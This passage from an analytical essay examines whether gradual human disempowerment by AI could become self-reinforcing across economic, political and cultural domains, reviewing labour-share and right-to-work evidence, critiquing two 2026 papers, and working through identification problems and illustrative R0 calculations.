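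Because the shape of newspaper markets is largely an accident of geography, this finding is good evidence that people with weaker local media have less control over politicians. Converting the effect into points of cultural and political leverage would still require a common measure of thin coverage, ignored voters and machine-written news.

### From politics back to wages

The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that workers' share of global income had fallen from 53.0 per cent in 2014 to 52.4 per cent in 2024. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the non-farm business sector at 53.8 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. These figures don't show that politics caused the decline. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributed about half of an earlier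 fall to cheaper investment goods, such as computers. Technology can therefore lower labour's share whether or not workers have lost political influence.

The clearest evidence that politics affects workers' leverage comes from US "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions from requiring the workers they represent to pay fees. Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, found that these laws lower both union membership and wages. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. After a state passed such a law, turnout was two to three percentage points lower, fewer working-class candidates won seats, and state policy became more conservative.

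Together the two studies describe a loop in which a political decision weakened workers economically, and their weaker unions then left them with less political influence. This is probably the best evidence that a loss in either domain, economic or political, can cause a loss in the other. To tell whether the loop gain exceeds one, researchers would still need to know how much economic leverage workers lost after the second political loss, compared with the first.

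Other rules seem to matter much less. In 1994, Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared companies founded just before and just after the change and found no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. A single number for the effect of politics on the economy would have to average over cases as different as these.

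### When people push back

Economic loss can also lead people to gain political influence. In the Swing riots of the early 1830s, English farm workers smashed the threshing machines that were replacing them. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that the machines caused more riots, especially where workers had few other jobs. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that areas close to riots were then more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832. In this case, at least part of the effect of economic loss was to reduce political loss.

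But the rioters gained little. The Act mainly gave the vote to middle-class men, and most farm workers had to wait until 1884. If people had kept losing leverage during those 52 years, a backlash might have come too late to stop the process.

Jedlička says the direct impact of such revolts is often short-lived but expects stronger resistance to AI, partly because many of the workers it threatens are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. US screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who would defend it. Mobilisation could therefore speed up losses as well as reverse them.

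The 2026 US midterm elections may be a more recent case. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If that is right, well-funded companies can't always get the politicians they want. But workers would regain economic leverage only if effective laws followed.

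### The argument over a closed loop

None of these studies follows a loss through all three domains and back to where it started, but two papers from 2026 state that such a loop exists. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that institutions will hand decisions to AI because people deliberate slowly, and that people will then become less able to contest those decisions. It says this happens in the economy, politics and culture at once, and that decline in each speeds up decline in the others.

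The formal model in the paper is much simpler. It has one variable, human capacity C, which changes from year to year according to

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U),

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, and U is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With complete delegation and no use, half of human capacity disappears in under four years. Nothing in the equation lets capacity grow. The paper reports that decline becomes irreversible for every set of rates it tested, but any positive rates would give this result, because the model leaves out recovery. There are also no separate variables for the three domains, so the model can't show that losses spread between them.

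The evidence for the rates is doubtful. The paper cites a 1989 book for an 8 per cent annual loss of expertise after the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. It also cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the loss of cognitive skills through disuse, although that article, judging by its title, is about short-term memory and found no decay over time.

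The paper reports, as an empirical test, that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Yet the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was closer to 5 per cent. The percentages would make sense if the total covered only prevention and emergency spending. Even then, a fall in prevention spending after a financial crisis would be weak evidence about AI.

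*Memetic Capture* puts culture at the start of the loop, because people's values determine how they govern everything else. As evidence that this is already happening, it offers the claim that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, citing a single work from 2014. The measured effects on votes are much smaller and more mixed than this claim implies. Both papers have the same author, Subramanyam Sahoo, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

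*Memetic Capture* also argues that cultural loss is hard to detect, since a culture that changes what people want leaves them with nothing to complain about. This is a serious problem for satisfaction surveys. But if contentment can't count as evidence against the theory, something else must. One possibility is the index the paper proposes, which would measure how much culture people make, how much they select, how often they interact with other people, and how diverse AI-generated culture is. Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, which suits democratic oversight but would make it hard to compare countries or estimate one cultural effect for all of them.

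Jedlička's case against the closed loop rests on social theory and historical analogies, which Jedlička describes as mainly heuristic. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect some negative entries in the matrix but doesn't estimate their size. Jedlička also expects AI to develop differently in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ. Such differences would help research by giving researchers different paths to compare.

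Another objection is that people's influence may have been declining before they relied on AI. The US National Center for Education Statistics reported that the share of American adults in the lowest literacy group rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and Gilens and Page's evidence of unequal influence ends in 2002. If people had already lost influence, a model that starts from healthy institutions would overestimate how quickly they recover, and might attribute to AI changes that have older causes.

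### The same curve from different causes

Even an excellent index of lost leverage wouldn't show whether losses reproduce. Better AI can replace workers, change how governments make decisions and produce more of what people read, all in the same year. Losses could then rise together in every domain without one causing another.

The equation for one domain shows how serious this is. If x is the current loss and P is the pressure from outside, then

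x′ = bx − gx + P, and so P = x′ + (g − b)x.

For any observed curve x and any choice of b, the second equation gives a path for P that reproduces the curve exactly. Take a loss that starts at 10 points and grows by 2 per cent a year, with people reversing existing losses at a rate of 0.2 a year. Three very different processes fit:

| R0 | Outside pressure at the start, growing by 2% a year | Loss after 20 years | Loss after 30 years if the pressure stops in year 20 |
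|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | None | 14.9 | 18.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 points a year | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| 0 | 2.2 points a year | 14.9 | 2.0 |

The curves are identical for the first 20 years, so measuring the loss more often or more precisely wouldn't help. Researchers would have to measure the outside pressure separately, or wait for it to change.

The growth rate of losses puts an upper limit on R0. As long as outside causes only add losses, P can't be negative, so b − g can't exceed the observed growth rate. In the example, R0 can't be higher than 1 + 0.02/0.2 = 1.1. If losses had fallen by 4 per cent a year for a while, the limit would be 0.8. A new law or a change of government that reduced losses from outside would make P negative, and the limit would no longer hold. There is no corresponding lower limit, since even very fast growth in losses is compatible with an R0 of zero.

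Data on how long losses last are similarly ambiguous. In Ross's model with a one-year lag, 89 per cent of a difference in democracy carries over to the next year, which implies that differences fade at about 0.11 a year. This observed rate is the recovery rate minus the rate at which losses reproduce. Political losses that on average lasted nine years and caused no others would fade at this rate, and so would losses that on average lasted 5.4 years and caused 0.4 more each. With a five-year lag, Ross's model gives a much faster rate of about 0.27 a year, so even the net rate depends on the choice of model.

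### Reflection and similarity

Economists call a version of this difficulty the reflection problem, after Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Manski compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost together. Someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell from the movements alone which caused the other. Similarly, a group's average behaviour may influence its members, or it may reflect what they all do for other reasons.

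Suppose researchers measure lost expertise in government agencies in many cities. They find that an agency using u units of AI, in a city whose agencies use ū on average, loses u + ū points of expertise. This result has two possible explanations.

- Each agency loses one point per unit of its own AI use, plus half the average loss in its city. The average loss is then twice the average use, and half of that is ū.
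- Agencies don't affect one another's expertise. Each loses one point per unit of its own use and another per unit of average use, perhaps because independent experts leave cities where little work remains for them.

The two explanations would produce the same data, however many agencies the researchers studied, but the best policy would differ. If a city taught one agency's staff to work without AI, the other agencies would benefit under the first explanation, but under the second they would benefit only if that agency also used less AI.

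Checking which loss came first often fails to distinguish reproduction from a common cause. Shalizi and Thomas (2011) show why in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Friends tend to resemble each other, a pattern they call homophily. If an unobserved trait affects both whom people know and what they later do, one person's past behaviour predicts a friend's future behaviour even if neither influences the other.

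Institutions can resemble one another in the same way. In an invented example, half of all agencies are short of money and have a 30 per cent chance each year of handing another task to AI. The rest are well funded and have a 5 per cent chance. Agencies cooperate only with others of their own type, and no agency influences another. If an agency's partner handed over a task last year, the agency has a 26 per cent chance of doing so this year. If the partner didn't, the chance is 16 per cent. A researcher without data on budgets would wrongly conclude that one agency's handover makes its partner's more likely.

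Data on budgets would solve the problem in this example. Real agencies may also resemble one another in their leadership, the age of their staff and their existing software. Shalizi and Thomas's result means that researchers can't rule out such explanations just by collecting a longer record of who did what and when.

### Local shocks and reversals

The most convincing studies of cross-effects have used a difference between places that affected one domain for reasons unrelated to the other domains. Examples include the boundaries of newspaper markets, the spread of a cable channel and the borders between states. For AI, researchers could compare towns that lost a newspaper because its owner went bankrupt elsewhere with similar towns that kept theirs. General improvements in AI would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

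However, comparing towns also cancels out anything that happens to the whole country. If job losses in some towns led Congress to weaken labour law everywhere, the comparison would miss that part of the loop. Local studies may therefore underestimate cross-effects that pass through national politics or media.

The estimates also depend on how long researchers follow a shock. In the three-domain illustration with an R0 of 0.9, the direct effect of economic loss on politics is 0.25, but the eventual political loss is about 0.7 times the eventual economic loss. Putting 0.7 into the matrix would count the indirect effects twice, because it already includes them. Doing this for all six cross-effects would raise the calculated R0 to 1.8.

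Lags are more useful when researchers know in advance how long an effect should take. If economic losses affect politics mainly through elections, political losses should increase after elections and not in between, whereas losses caused directly by steadily improving AI wouldn't follow the electoral calendar. Elections also change many other things, so this test would work best where different places vote in different years.

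Reversals are the most informative, as the last column of the table suggests. If AI use stopped, losses that didn't reproduce would soon fade, while losses with an R0 of 1.1 would keep growing. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in 2023. Even if the block had removed all the pressure, losses in the example would have changed by less than 0.2 per cent in a month at an R0 of either 0.9 or 1.1. The change might have been noticeable only without reproduction, when losses fall by about 1.7 per cent a month.

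It may be more practical to reverse one loss and see whether the others recover. Michigan repealed its right-to-work law in 2023, so researchers can now compare its border counties with their neighbours again. If turnout and working-class representation recover as far as they fell after such laws passed elsewhere, the political loss depended on the economic one. If unions recover but turnout and representation don't, the political loss may have become entrenched, or something else may have caused it.

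### A range for R0

Without such studies, one can only try a range of values. Suppose that losses last five years on average, that each domain reproduces 0.4 of its own losses, as before, and that each cross-effect is between 0.1 and 0.5. This range is only illustrative, although both conversions of Ross's estimate fall within it. If all six cross-effects equal c, then R0 = 0.4 + 2c.

| Each cross-effect | R0 | Losses once outside pressure stops |
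|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | Halve in about nine years |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Stay the same |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | Double in about nine years |

If the cross-effects differ from one another, R0 still lies between 0.6 and 1.4, because it rises with each of them, but the extremes are less likely because high values tend to offset low ones. If each cross-effect is equally likely to take any value in the range, independently of the others, R0 falls between about 0.83 and 1.15 in 90 per cent of cases and exceeds one in about 46 per cent.

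This 46 per cent depends on an arbitrary choice of range, so it isn't the probability that human disempowerment sustains itself. Raising the upper limit for each cross-effect from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase it to roughly 77 per cent. Allowing the own-effects to vary from 0.2 to 0.6 would also widen the range of R0, to between 0.4 and 1.6.

All these figures also assume that there is no backlash. In the worst case in the table, every cross-effect is 0.5 and R0 is 1.4. If each point of economic loss led people to win back 0.5 points of political leverage instead of losing 0.5, with everything else unchanged, the largest eigenvalue would fall from 1.4 to 0.9. Losses would then fade, even with the other five cross-effects still at the top of the range.
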